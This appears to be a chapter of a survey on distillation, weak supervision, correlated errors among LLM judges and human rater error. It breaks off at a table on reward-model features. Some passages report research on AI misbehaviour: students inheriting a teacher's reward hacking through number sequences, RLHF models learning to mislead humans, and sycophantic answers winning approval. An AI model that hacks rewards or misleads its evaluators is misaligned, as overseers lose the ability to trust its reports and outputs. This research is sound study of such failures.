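DeepSeek's teacher model got much of its ability from reinforcement learning with a verifier, on problems in fields such as mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how a partly trained version then wrote candidate solutions. The team kept the best solutions and added other kinds of text to make about 800,000 examples. The model card quoted in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) gives the same number of examples for distilling a 7-billion-parameter student.

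*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500, a set of easier ones:

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Several stages, mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, 14B | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen, 7B | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 |
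| Qwen, 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 |

Both 32B models started from the same base model. The one that imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than the one that trained on rewards for its own attempts, and even the 7B student beat the reward-trained model. Training can continue after distillation. The survey also lists a version of the 7B student that reached 69.8 after further reinforcement learning.

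Single scores on so few problems are unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's answers. Its AIME 2024 score ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 percent. A difference of a few points between students therefore means little, but a difference of 25 points is harder to attribute to chance.

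A much smaller training set can also work for some students and tasks. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 worked solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K student scored 87.0 percent on the MATH problems, against 91.4 percent for DeepSeek's. At 1.5 billion, the scores were 42.6 and 81.8 percent. On the harder AIME problems, even the 32B s1K student scored only 36.7 percent, against 83.3 percent for DeepSeek's. The amount of data may not fully explain these gaps, since the two sets of solutions differed in other ways and DeepSeek started its 7B student from a model that already specialised in mathematics.

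Qwen's "strong-to-weak distillation" combines text written by the teacher with text written by the student. In the version that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for Qwen's image-and-text models, the student first learns from the teachers' responses (the off-policy phase), then writes its own and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them (the on-policy phase). *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a similar recipe with a 30B teacher and a 4B student. The student first trained on 20,000 solutions by the teacher, then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, which gave the teacher 200,000 answers to label.

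### What the student picks up

A student can learn anything that affects the teacher's labels, including the teacher's knowledge, mistakes and style. The missing digit and the mathematics scores are both examples of a student learning the teacher's knowledge.

The student learns the teacher's systematic mistakes, while the random ones mostly cancel out. In *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022), a student trained only on a teacher's correct labels for CIFAR-10 photographs was clearly more accurate than one trained on all of the teacher's labels. Soft labels may reduce the harm from these mistakes, because the correct class is often the teacher's second choice. Kontonis and colleagues describe an image classifier with 1,000 classes whose first choice was correct 53 percent of the time and whose top ten choices included the correct class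 84 percent of the time.

A student model learns its teacher's style because every word of a written answer serves as a label, including words that have nothing to do with correctness. An early version of DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The company later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its performance, and trained it on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. A student trained on the finished model's answers also learns the style that this training produced.

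### How language models err as annotators

When a language model mislabels data, the cause can be the model or an unclear task. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They used four educational tasks with ordered labels, such as rating how grammatical a learner's sentence is on a four-level scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items per task. Two graduate students, who had the same instructions as the models, labelled 40 of these items.

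An error of one level counted as a boundary error, and anything larger as a conceptual one. For each type, Xu and colleagues took the human error rate *h* and the model's error rate *m*, and attributed a share

*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

to the task. The rest of *m* counted as the model's own error. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the error attributed to the task differed by less than 1 percent between them. Different prompts also left it largely unchanged. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts mainly reduce the model's own errors, and that the remainder sets a ceiling on accuracy.

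Some of this stability comes from the formula itself. If people are wrong on 10 percent of items and a model's error rate falls from 40 to 30 percent, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8 to 7.5 percent. The formula also uses only error rates, so it would give the same result if people and models were wrong about entirely different items. The experiment shows that GPT-5 made fewer errors, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining errors are unavoidable.

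A model's own labelling errors are often systematic in the sense used here, although Xu and colleagues call them random and use "systematic" for errors from unclear tasks. Studies they review found that models favour longer options and options that come early in a list, and a student model could learn both biases from the labels.

Small changes in the instructions can matter more than you would expect from the average error rate. Xu and colleagues cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which a handful of rewordings of the instructions could make any result statistically significant.

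### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can pass on a trait through labels that contain no mistakes and seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this *subliminal learning*. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The teacher gets a hidden instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and then writes sequences of numbers. A student trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. Afterwards, the student is more likely to answer "emerald" when asked for its favourite colour, and sometimes more likely to name related colours.

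A teacher model can pass on behaviours as well as preferences. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher tended to cheat in a game by hacking. Students trained only on numbers it generated attempted to hack in 58.3 percent of episodes. In all the study's experiments, the students showed the trait less strongly than their teachers did.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, the output on number prompts is *u* + *v* and the fondness for owls is *v*. Raising the teacher's *v* by 1 also raises its output on number prompts by 1. The student starts from the original weights and trains to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.5. This makes the student fonder of owls, although no training example mentioned them. In a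 student with different starting weights, the weights that affect numbers might have no effect on its fondness for owls, or might change it in the opposite direction.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that shared starting weights are required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with 160-million-parameter Pythia models, some of which differed only in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred a certain animal, and control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

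| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the weakest of these effects was well beyond chance, so shared starting weights make transfer through numbers much stronger but aren't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and designs. They caution that the strongest results across different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language, so the effects may differ in practical use.

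Subliminal learning limits what filtering can do. The numbers contain no mentions of an animal to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained. In those cases, the preference lies in the frequencies across the whole dataset, so checking each line would not reveal any to delete. In another model family, OLMo, only 5 to 36 percent remained, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The features of the data that carry the trait seem to differ between models.

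Soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities, can pass on a trait even if the text shows no sign of it. When students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from those tokens sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights did not consistently pick up more of the trait from soft labels, although they did from numbers.

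A developer can choose a teacher unrelated to the student, which helps most when the labels are hard. It also makes sense to test the student for traits unrelated to the task, because its accuracy on the task won't reveal them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

### Earlier work on doubtful teacher labels

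Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that student models could be more accurate than the labels they trained on. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) used Codex, a 175-billion-parameter teacher, to label the grammatical structure of sentences. Given 50 human-labelled examples, the teacher achieved an F1 score of 74.5. A 220-million-parameter student trained on the teacher's labels scored 77.2. The same student produced nothing useful when trained on the 50 human labels alone.

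Zhao found that the student fitted the teacher's more accurate labels sooner than the less accurate ones, so partway through training its predictions were better than some of the labels it had yet to fit. Zhao therefore trained one student on the labels it fitted best, had that student relabel the rest, and trained a final student on both sets. The final student scored 78.6.

Iliopoulos and colleagues instead gave doubtful labels less weight. Let *p* be the chance that the teacher is wrong about an example, and *d* the student's penalty under the wrong label divided by its penalty under the correct one. The weight is

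1 / (1 + *p*(*d* − 1))

Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the wrong class 0.1, and the teacher is wrong 20 percent of the time. The two penalties are 0.105 and 2.303, so their ratio *d* is about 21.9 and the weight is about 0.19. The average penalty under the teacher's labels is 0.545, and multiplying it by the weight gives 0.105, the penalty under the correct label.

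In practice *p* and *d* are unknown. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated them from a separate set of correctly labelled examples, between 500 and 10,000 depending on the experiment. They assumed that the teacher is wrong more often when it is less confident. The gains were small. With 7,500 correct labels on CIFAR-10, the teacher reached 67.2 percent accuracy, an ordinary student 68.3 and a student trained with weighted labels 69.0. With 17,500, the teacher reached 78.5 percent and both students scored slightly lower.

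Kontonis and colleagues followed this with a method that keeps the labels unchanged and adds the teacher's estimated errors to the student's prediction during training. For a yes/no label, let *s* be the student's probability for "right" and *α* the teacher's estimated accuracy. The method compares the teacher's label with *αs* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *s*). If *α* is 0.8, a student that is certain of a correct answer effectively predicts that the teacher will label it "right" 80 percent of the time. This matches the teacher's labels on average, so training no longer pushes the student towards the teacher's mistakes. In their tests, this method consistently did better than weighting.

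Both methods depend on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher assigns the same confidence to confidently worded false answers as to true ones, both kinds of answer get the same *α*, and the student still learns the mistakes. Where answers are easy to check, developers do not need to estimate the teacher's uncertainty. In their recipes, DeepSeek and Qwen discard solutions that fail the check. Researchers later also studied how far a more capable student can surpass the teacher that labels its data.

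## Combining several imperfect labellers

A developer without one reliable labeller may still have several imperfect ones, such as a few annotators, some hand-written rules, an incomplete database and two or three language models. Training on such labels is a form of *weak supervision*. When two labellers disagree, at least one is wrong, so their disagreements give some information about their accuracy even when nobody knows the true labels.

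The simplest way to combine labels from several labellers is a majority vote, but this gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. To do better, the developer needs to know which labellers are more careful.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates the true labels and the labellers' error rates together. Starting from a guess, it alternates between using the estimated labels to calculate each labeller's error rates and using those error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be true. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

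Suppose labellers A, B and C each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the answers are true and that each labeller is equally accurate on true and false ones. (The full method gives each labeller separate false-positive and false-negative rates.) With invented counts, the votes look like this:

| Votes | Answers | Chance that the majority is correct, round 1 | The same chance once the estimates settle |
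|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Only A disagrees | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| Only B disagrees | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Only C disagrees | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The first round treats the majority vote as the truth. A matches it on 87 answers, and B and C on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.

The next step uses these accuracies to reconsider the votes. When only A disagrees, either B and C are right and A is wrong, or the reverse. The relative probabilities of these two cases are 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.13 = 0.081 and 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.87 = 0.038, so the majority has a 68 percent chance of being right.

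The last step of the round is to recalculate each labeller's accuracy, counting each answer by its chance of being correct. A disagreed with both B and C on 13 answers, and each of these now counts as 0.32 of a correct answer for A instead of none. A's accuracy is now 85 percent, and B's and C's are each 74 percent.

Repeating the two steps widens the gap. In the seventh round, the chance that B and C are correct when they both disagree with A falls below one half, and the accuracies eventually settle at 90, 70 and 70 percent. At those rates, a majority vote would be correct on about 87 of the 100 answers, while A alone would be correct on 90. The votes of B and C are still useful because they show how much to trust A on each answer.

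It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Two labellers with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *P* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Rearranging gives

2*P* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

In the table, A agrees with B on 66 answers and with C on 66, while B and C agree on 58. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so *a* is 0.9. We also have to assume that the labellers are right more often than not, because accuracies of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for the others would fit equally well.

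### Rules that vote or abstain

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, applied the same idea to programs. Users write *labelling functions*, short programs that either label an example or abstain. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned this into a complete system in *Snorkel*. One of their tasks was to find sentences in medical papers stating that a chemical causes a disease. One labelling function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If it does, the function votes yes when the chemical comes first and no when the disease comes first. If it doesn't, the function abstains. Other functions can look up the pair in a database or pass on the labels of a crowd worker or a weak classifier.

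A *label model* then combines the votes. In its basic form, each function votes with probability *β*, and its vote is correct with probability *α*. For a given true label, the function votes correctly with probability *βα*, votes wrongly with probability *β*(1 − *α*) and abstains with probability 1 − *β*. The model multiplies these probabilities across the functions, and training picks the values of *α* and *β* that make the observed votes most likely. Ratner and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that this is equivalent to the basic model for crowds of human labellers.

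Weighting votes helps most when each example gets a few that conflict. A single vote has nothing to be weighted against, and when there are very many votes, a simple majority is usually right anyway. In five applications, Snorkel's label model was between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The gain was largest in radiology, where examples had an average of 2.3 votes.

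The label model has no votes to combine when every labelling function abstains on an example, which is common. In the four applications in the 2016 paper, only 8 to 54 percent of examples received any vote. Snorkel therefore trains another model, the *final model*, using the label model's probabilities as soft labels.

The final model takes the whole sentence as input, so it can learn from words that no labelling function checks. All 33 of Ratner and colleagues' functions abstained on "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but a neural network trained on the other examples correctly classified the sentence as reporting a harmful effect. On four public datasets, Snorkel's results came within 3.6 percent on average of those from large hand-labelled training sets.

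The 2016 paper also proves that, with a fixed set of functions, more unlabelled data can reduce the final model's error as quickly as more labelled data normally would. One condition is that once the votes are known, the features give no further information about the true label. The labeller who believes confident wording violates this condition, because an answer marked "right" is more likely to be false if it is worded confidently. If all the functions had the same habit, the guarantee would not apply.

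### What independence is worth

The label model multiplies probabilities on the assumption that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. This means that if we know an answer is false, learning that labeller A marked it true should not change our estimate of whether labeller B did too.

Whether labellers' errors are independent makes a large difference to the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three labellers are each 80 percent accurate. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always err on the same answers, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as any one of them. With nine labellers, the two figures are 98 and 80 percent.

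Labellers can err on the same answers without copying one another, because some answers are harder to judge. Suppose three labellers are each right on 95 percent of easy answers and 65 percent of hard ones, with equally many of each, and their errors are independent within each group. Each labeller's overall accuracy is 80 percent. Their majority vote is right on 99 percent of the easy answers and 72 percent of the hard ones, or about 86 percent overall, compared with about 90 percent if each labeller had an 80 percent chance of being right on every answer.

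Dependence between labellers can also distort the label model's estimates of which ones are good. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labelling functions. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, no better than chance. The other five are 99 percent accurate and err independently. A label model that assumes all ten are independent rates the first group at 100 percent and the second at 50 percent, because it treats the five identical votes as the correct label, and the good functions match that label only half the time.

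### An error that every labeller shares

When all the labellers make the same mistake, their votes contain no sign of it. Suppose A, B and C mark 100 answers and agree on every one. Here are two possible truths:

| Answers | Mark from all three | Truth in case 1 | Truth in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plainly worded | Right | True | True |
| 30 plainly worded | Wrong | False | False |
| 10 confidently worded | Right | True | False |

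In case 1 the labellers are perfect. In case 2 they are 90 percent accurate, and all three give the same ten wrong answers. The votes are identical, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same result in both cases. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that every labeller is 100 percent accurate.

The independence assumption rules out case 2, where each labeller accepts 10 of the 40 false answers, or a quarter. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a given false answer only one time in 64, which averages less than one of the 40. Ten shared errors would be extremely unlikely, so the method classifies those ten answers as true. If each labeller also made a few random errors, the method could estimate those quite well and still miss the ten shared ones.

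Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the general point that disagreements between numerical labels reveal how the labellers' errors differ, but not the part they have in common. This is because adding any amount to an example's true value and subtracting the same amount from every labeller's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Li and Cai study which labellers a student should learn from, given which of their errors it would inherit. They construct two cases with identical labels where the best weights for two labellers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other, so the labels alone do not determine the best weights.

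### How often language-model judges err together

Developers often use a panel of language models to judge answers, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of unreliable verifiers in *Checking the Checkers* and cite one that measured how much these models' mistakes differ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to label each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the ground truth.

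If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0, one judge's errors don't help to predict the other's, and at 1 they err on exactly the same items. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average correlation *φ*, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

which for nine judges comes to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. In other words, the average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

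The panel's majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, but would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

Judges from the same model family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, and the most correlated pair came from different companies (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

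Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But the problem remained on 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and the panel had 2.67 effective votes on those items. The problem also appeared on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses when the correct choice is fixed in advance. There the panel had 1.99 effective votes and was 92.7 percent accurate, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge.

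Part of the correlation arises because some items are hard for all the judges. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, which accounted for 7 percent of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy, or 14 percent with finer groups. The real share could be larger, because human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might share fewer errors. For anyone relying on a panel's verdicts, it matters little whether the judges err together because they had similar training or because the items are hard.

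Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the votes. On the main test it was 70.7 percent accurate, slightly worse than a majority vote. Its best result was on a test of choosing the more likely explanation, where it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent. The best single judge scored 91.2 percent on that test, but identifying that judge requires correct labels.

Training methods still use agreement between labellers as a sign of reliability. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score each step of a model's reasoning about biology. The labels come from a language-model judge prompted in three ways, and from models that continue the reasoning to see whether it reaches the known final answer. A majority vote decides each step's label, and the method rates that label's reliability by how much the labellers agree on that step and on similar ones.

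These labellers are more varied than nine judges answering the same question, and the continuations add some outside information through the final answers. Still, if the labellers misjudge a whole class of similar steps, they will agree on each of those steps and on all its neighbours. Chan and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that a label's estimated reliability equals its actual chance of being correct, and shared errors would make that estimate too high.

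### Modelling the dependence

If a developer knows how the labellers' errors are related, the label model can take this into account. Suppose half of all answers are true, and two judges each accept 80 percent of true answers and 20 percent of false ones. They judge true answers independently but always accept the same false ones. If the label model assumes full independence, it treats an answer that both accept as 16 times as likely to be true as false, since (0.8/0.2)² = 16. The judges jointly accept 64 percent of true answers and 20 percent of false ones, so the correct ratio is 3.2. The chance that the answer is true is therefore 76 percent, rather than the 94 percent calculated under independence.

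*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes a family of label models that make this kind of correction. These models can include a term for each pair of votes as well as a weight for each vote. When the links between judges are the same for true and false answers, the result reduces to a weighted vote with adjusted weights. In the example above, the judges' errors coincide only on false answers, so the label model needs the pairwise terms. The correction also requires knowing how often the judges accept the same false answers, which nobody can count directly without knowing which answers are false.

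In the 2016 version of data programming, users gave the label model this information. They could specify, for example, that two functions were similar or that one corrected another's mistakes. This raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text.

Snorkel instead looks for correlated pairs in the votes themselves, assuming that few pairs are correlated. Ratner and colleagues tested this with 125 functions that participants in a user study had written to find mentions of married couples. With some of the correlations included, the label model scored 56.6, while the best participant's own functions scored 50.0. Pooling the functions may account for some of that gain. This method can reveal that two functions are near copies of each other, but if every function makes the same mistake, their agreement looks the same as accuracy.

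*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared errors. It assumes that each judge's score depends on the quality of the response and on other hidden factors, such as the response's length. It recovers a small number of hidden factors, and separates them from direct links between judges by using the fact that a hidden factor affects many judges at once, while a direct link affects only how two judges' scores are related.

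The method must then identify which factor is quality. By default, it picks the factor that explains the most shared variation in the judges' scores. If all the judges responded more to length than to quality, this rule would pick length. When the rule may be unreliable, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly, or using a small set of responses rated by people.

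In reported tests on 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8 percent compared with a majority vote. The largest reduction was on UltraFeedback, a set of scored responses, where the error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. Averaging the judges' scores gave an error of 0.686, so CARE's improvement over the average was about 9 percent. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with yes/no labels or preferences. The two versions sometimes differed widely in accuracy. On a set of preferences between pairs of comments on Reddit posts, one scored 69.5 percent and the other 54.3 percent, while a majority vote scored 62.6 percent.

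Kohli had less success weighting the nine judges by the correlations between their errors. This closed about a fifth of the gap to independent judges on RewardBench, but did worse than a majority vote on the test of likelier explanations. Kohli used correct labels to estimate the correlations, which a developer without such labels could not do. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, but did not test CARE itself. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement and note that neither study tried its corrections in reinforcement learning.

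Trusted labels can supply information that the votes lack. In Li and Cai's setting, at most *m* − 1 of the numbers needed to choose the best weights for *m* labellers remain unknown, and a developer can estimate them from a sample of correctly labelled examples. The number of examples needed depends on those unknown numbers and on the noise in the sample, not on the size of the student.

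## How human raters err, and what trained models show of it

People supply most trusted labels, as well as the ratings used to train reward models. A *rater* is a person who labels by judgement, for example by marking an answer right or choosing the better of two answers. Raters make mistakes for many reasons, and whether a model trained on their labels will repeat a mistake depends largely on the reason for it.

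### Why raters get labels wrong

Suppose a rater marks 1,000 factual answers as right or wrong. The common causes of error would look like this:

| Cause | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | The rater means "wrong" and clicks "right" | Random |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody has said whether a date that is one year out counts as right | Systematic if raters settle on the same wrong reading |
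| Missing knowledge | The rater can't tell a true claim about medicine from a plausible false one | Systematic, because it depends on the topic |
| Too little time | The rater checks the easy answers and accepts the others if they look right | Systematic, because it depends on difficulty and appearance |
| Preferences | The rater favours long, confident or agreeable answers | Systematic |

Tired raters make more mistakes, so *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends short tasks and practice rounds. If the answers appear in random order, these extra mistakes are still random.

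Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer often judge it by their preferences instead. A rater who can't check a date, for example, may go by confident wording, which is easy to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. A *sycophantic* answer tells people what they seem to want to hear, for example by agreeing with an opinion they have just given.

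### When there is no single right answer

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Kraus and Kroll give three sentences that a rater might classify as factual or as religious opinion. Nearly everyone would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual and would call a claim about which religions are the most peaceful an opinion. A sentence that describes some men's misery and ends "Bless them!" is harder to classify, and Kraus and Kroll expect the answers to vary with where the raters live and who they are.

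Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks with one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. In the middle are tasks with clear guidelines but some ambiguous cases, such as saying what a picture shows. At the other end are judgements that draw on a person's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They argue that developers should keep the spread of answers for these judgements instead of reducing it to one label. Some of the disagreement still comes from slips and misread instructions, and isn't worth keeping. They suggest running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would remove the disagreement.

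A reward model can't by itself distinguish disagreement among raters from guessing. If half the raters prefer a short answer and half prefer a long one, the standard formula for preferences gives both answers the same score, as it would if every rater had guessed.

### How researchers measure rater error

The cheapest measure is how often two raters agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

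*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two raters each mark 70 percent of answers "right", they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, even if they marked at random. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) analyzes ratings that OpenAI collected from 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. It measures agreement beyond chance with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. For factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, kappa was 0.31. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so raters could often agree without telling good summaries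 from bad ones.

High agreement among raters can also hide a shared mistake. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who worked hard to make their raters agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The rules were clear enough for everyone to follow, but few viewers would have accepted that the two programmes were similarly violent.

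A model can agree with human raters more than they agree with one another and still fail to measure what they were meant to rate. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of mathematics lessons in American schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to compare their scoring, but the correlation between two raters was only between 0.19 and 0.47, depending on the aspect of teaching. Hardy trained several models on lesson transcripts and these ratings. On all 13 aspects, the models' scores correlated more strongly with a human rater's scores than another human's did.

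Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between teachers, rather than differences between lessons, raters or moments in a lesson. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, this share was 15 percent in the human ratings and zero in the models' ratings. Hardy concludes that the models had learned speech patterns that correlated with high scores but weren't specific to good explanations. Judged only by their correlation with human raters, the models would have seemed better than human.

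The alternative to measuring agreement is to check the labels against a more reliable source.

### Audits of test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Researchers had often assumed that such labels were correct.

For each set, they took a model's predictions on examples whose labels it had not trained on. From these, they estimated how often each class carried another class's label, and so how many errors there were. They then flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model most strongly preferred another label to the given one. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed it. About half of the flagged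 examples turned out to be errors.

On average across the datasets, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 0.15 percent for MNIST's digits, 5.8 percent for ImageNet's photographs, and 10.1 percent for a set of quick drawings.

These estimates are lower bounds, because the model could miss errors. Experts also checked ImageNet images that the model had not flagged, and judged 16 percent of their labels to be wrong. Including these errors raises the estimate for ImageNet from 6 to about 20 percent. The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, and a model that has learned a labelling mistake will not flag it.

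Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 ImageNet models against the original test labels and against corrected ones. The overall ranking barely changed, but on the images whose original labels were wrong, it nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If about 9 percent of the test labels had been wrong instead of 2.9 percent, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

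The models had not trained on these test images, so they couldn't have memorised the wrong labels. NASNet matched those labels more often than other models did, so it must have learned something that made the labellers' mistakes predictable. This is evidence that the errors were systematic, but it doesn't show how NASNet learned the pattern. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may fit mistakes in the training labels more closely, or that developers may have chosen designs that scored well on the flawed test set. The corrected ImageNet labels may also favour networks in the ResNet family, because a ResNet-50 proposed each one before people accepted it.

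### Errors in answer keys that experts wrote

Answer keys written by experts can still contain errors. FrontierMath tests AI models on original mathematics problems that specialists wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

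Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, published a new version that June after people had reviewed the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals among the original 350 problems. The 50 hardest problems were no more error-prone than the others, with 12 corrected and 7 removed.

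Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a consulting agency, reports that early human reviews found errors in only about 1 in 20 problems. One possible reason for the gap is that a reviewer who reads the author's solution can make the same mistake, while a model that solves the problem from scratch may reach a different answer. The reviews may also have counted different things as errors.

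The same post reports that all models scored higher after the corrections and that their ranking stayed broadly the same. Northcutt and colleagues had also found that overall rankings were stable. A wrong answer in the key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly, so a flawed test can still rank models fairly well while understating what they can do. Training on the wrong answers would be much more harmful, since the model would be rewarded only for reaching them.

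### What reward models learn from preferences

A reward model is meant to learn what makes an answer good, but it can use any feature that helps predict the raters' choices. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. The model was trained on several datasets, including one from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of conversations. In each pair, a person had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply. The paper compared this model with an earlier version trained only on the other datasets.

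They had GPT-4 label every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the developers wanted to reward. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. They then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score, holding the others constant:

| Feature | Before training on Anthropic's data | After |
|---|---|---|
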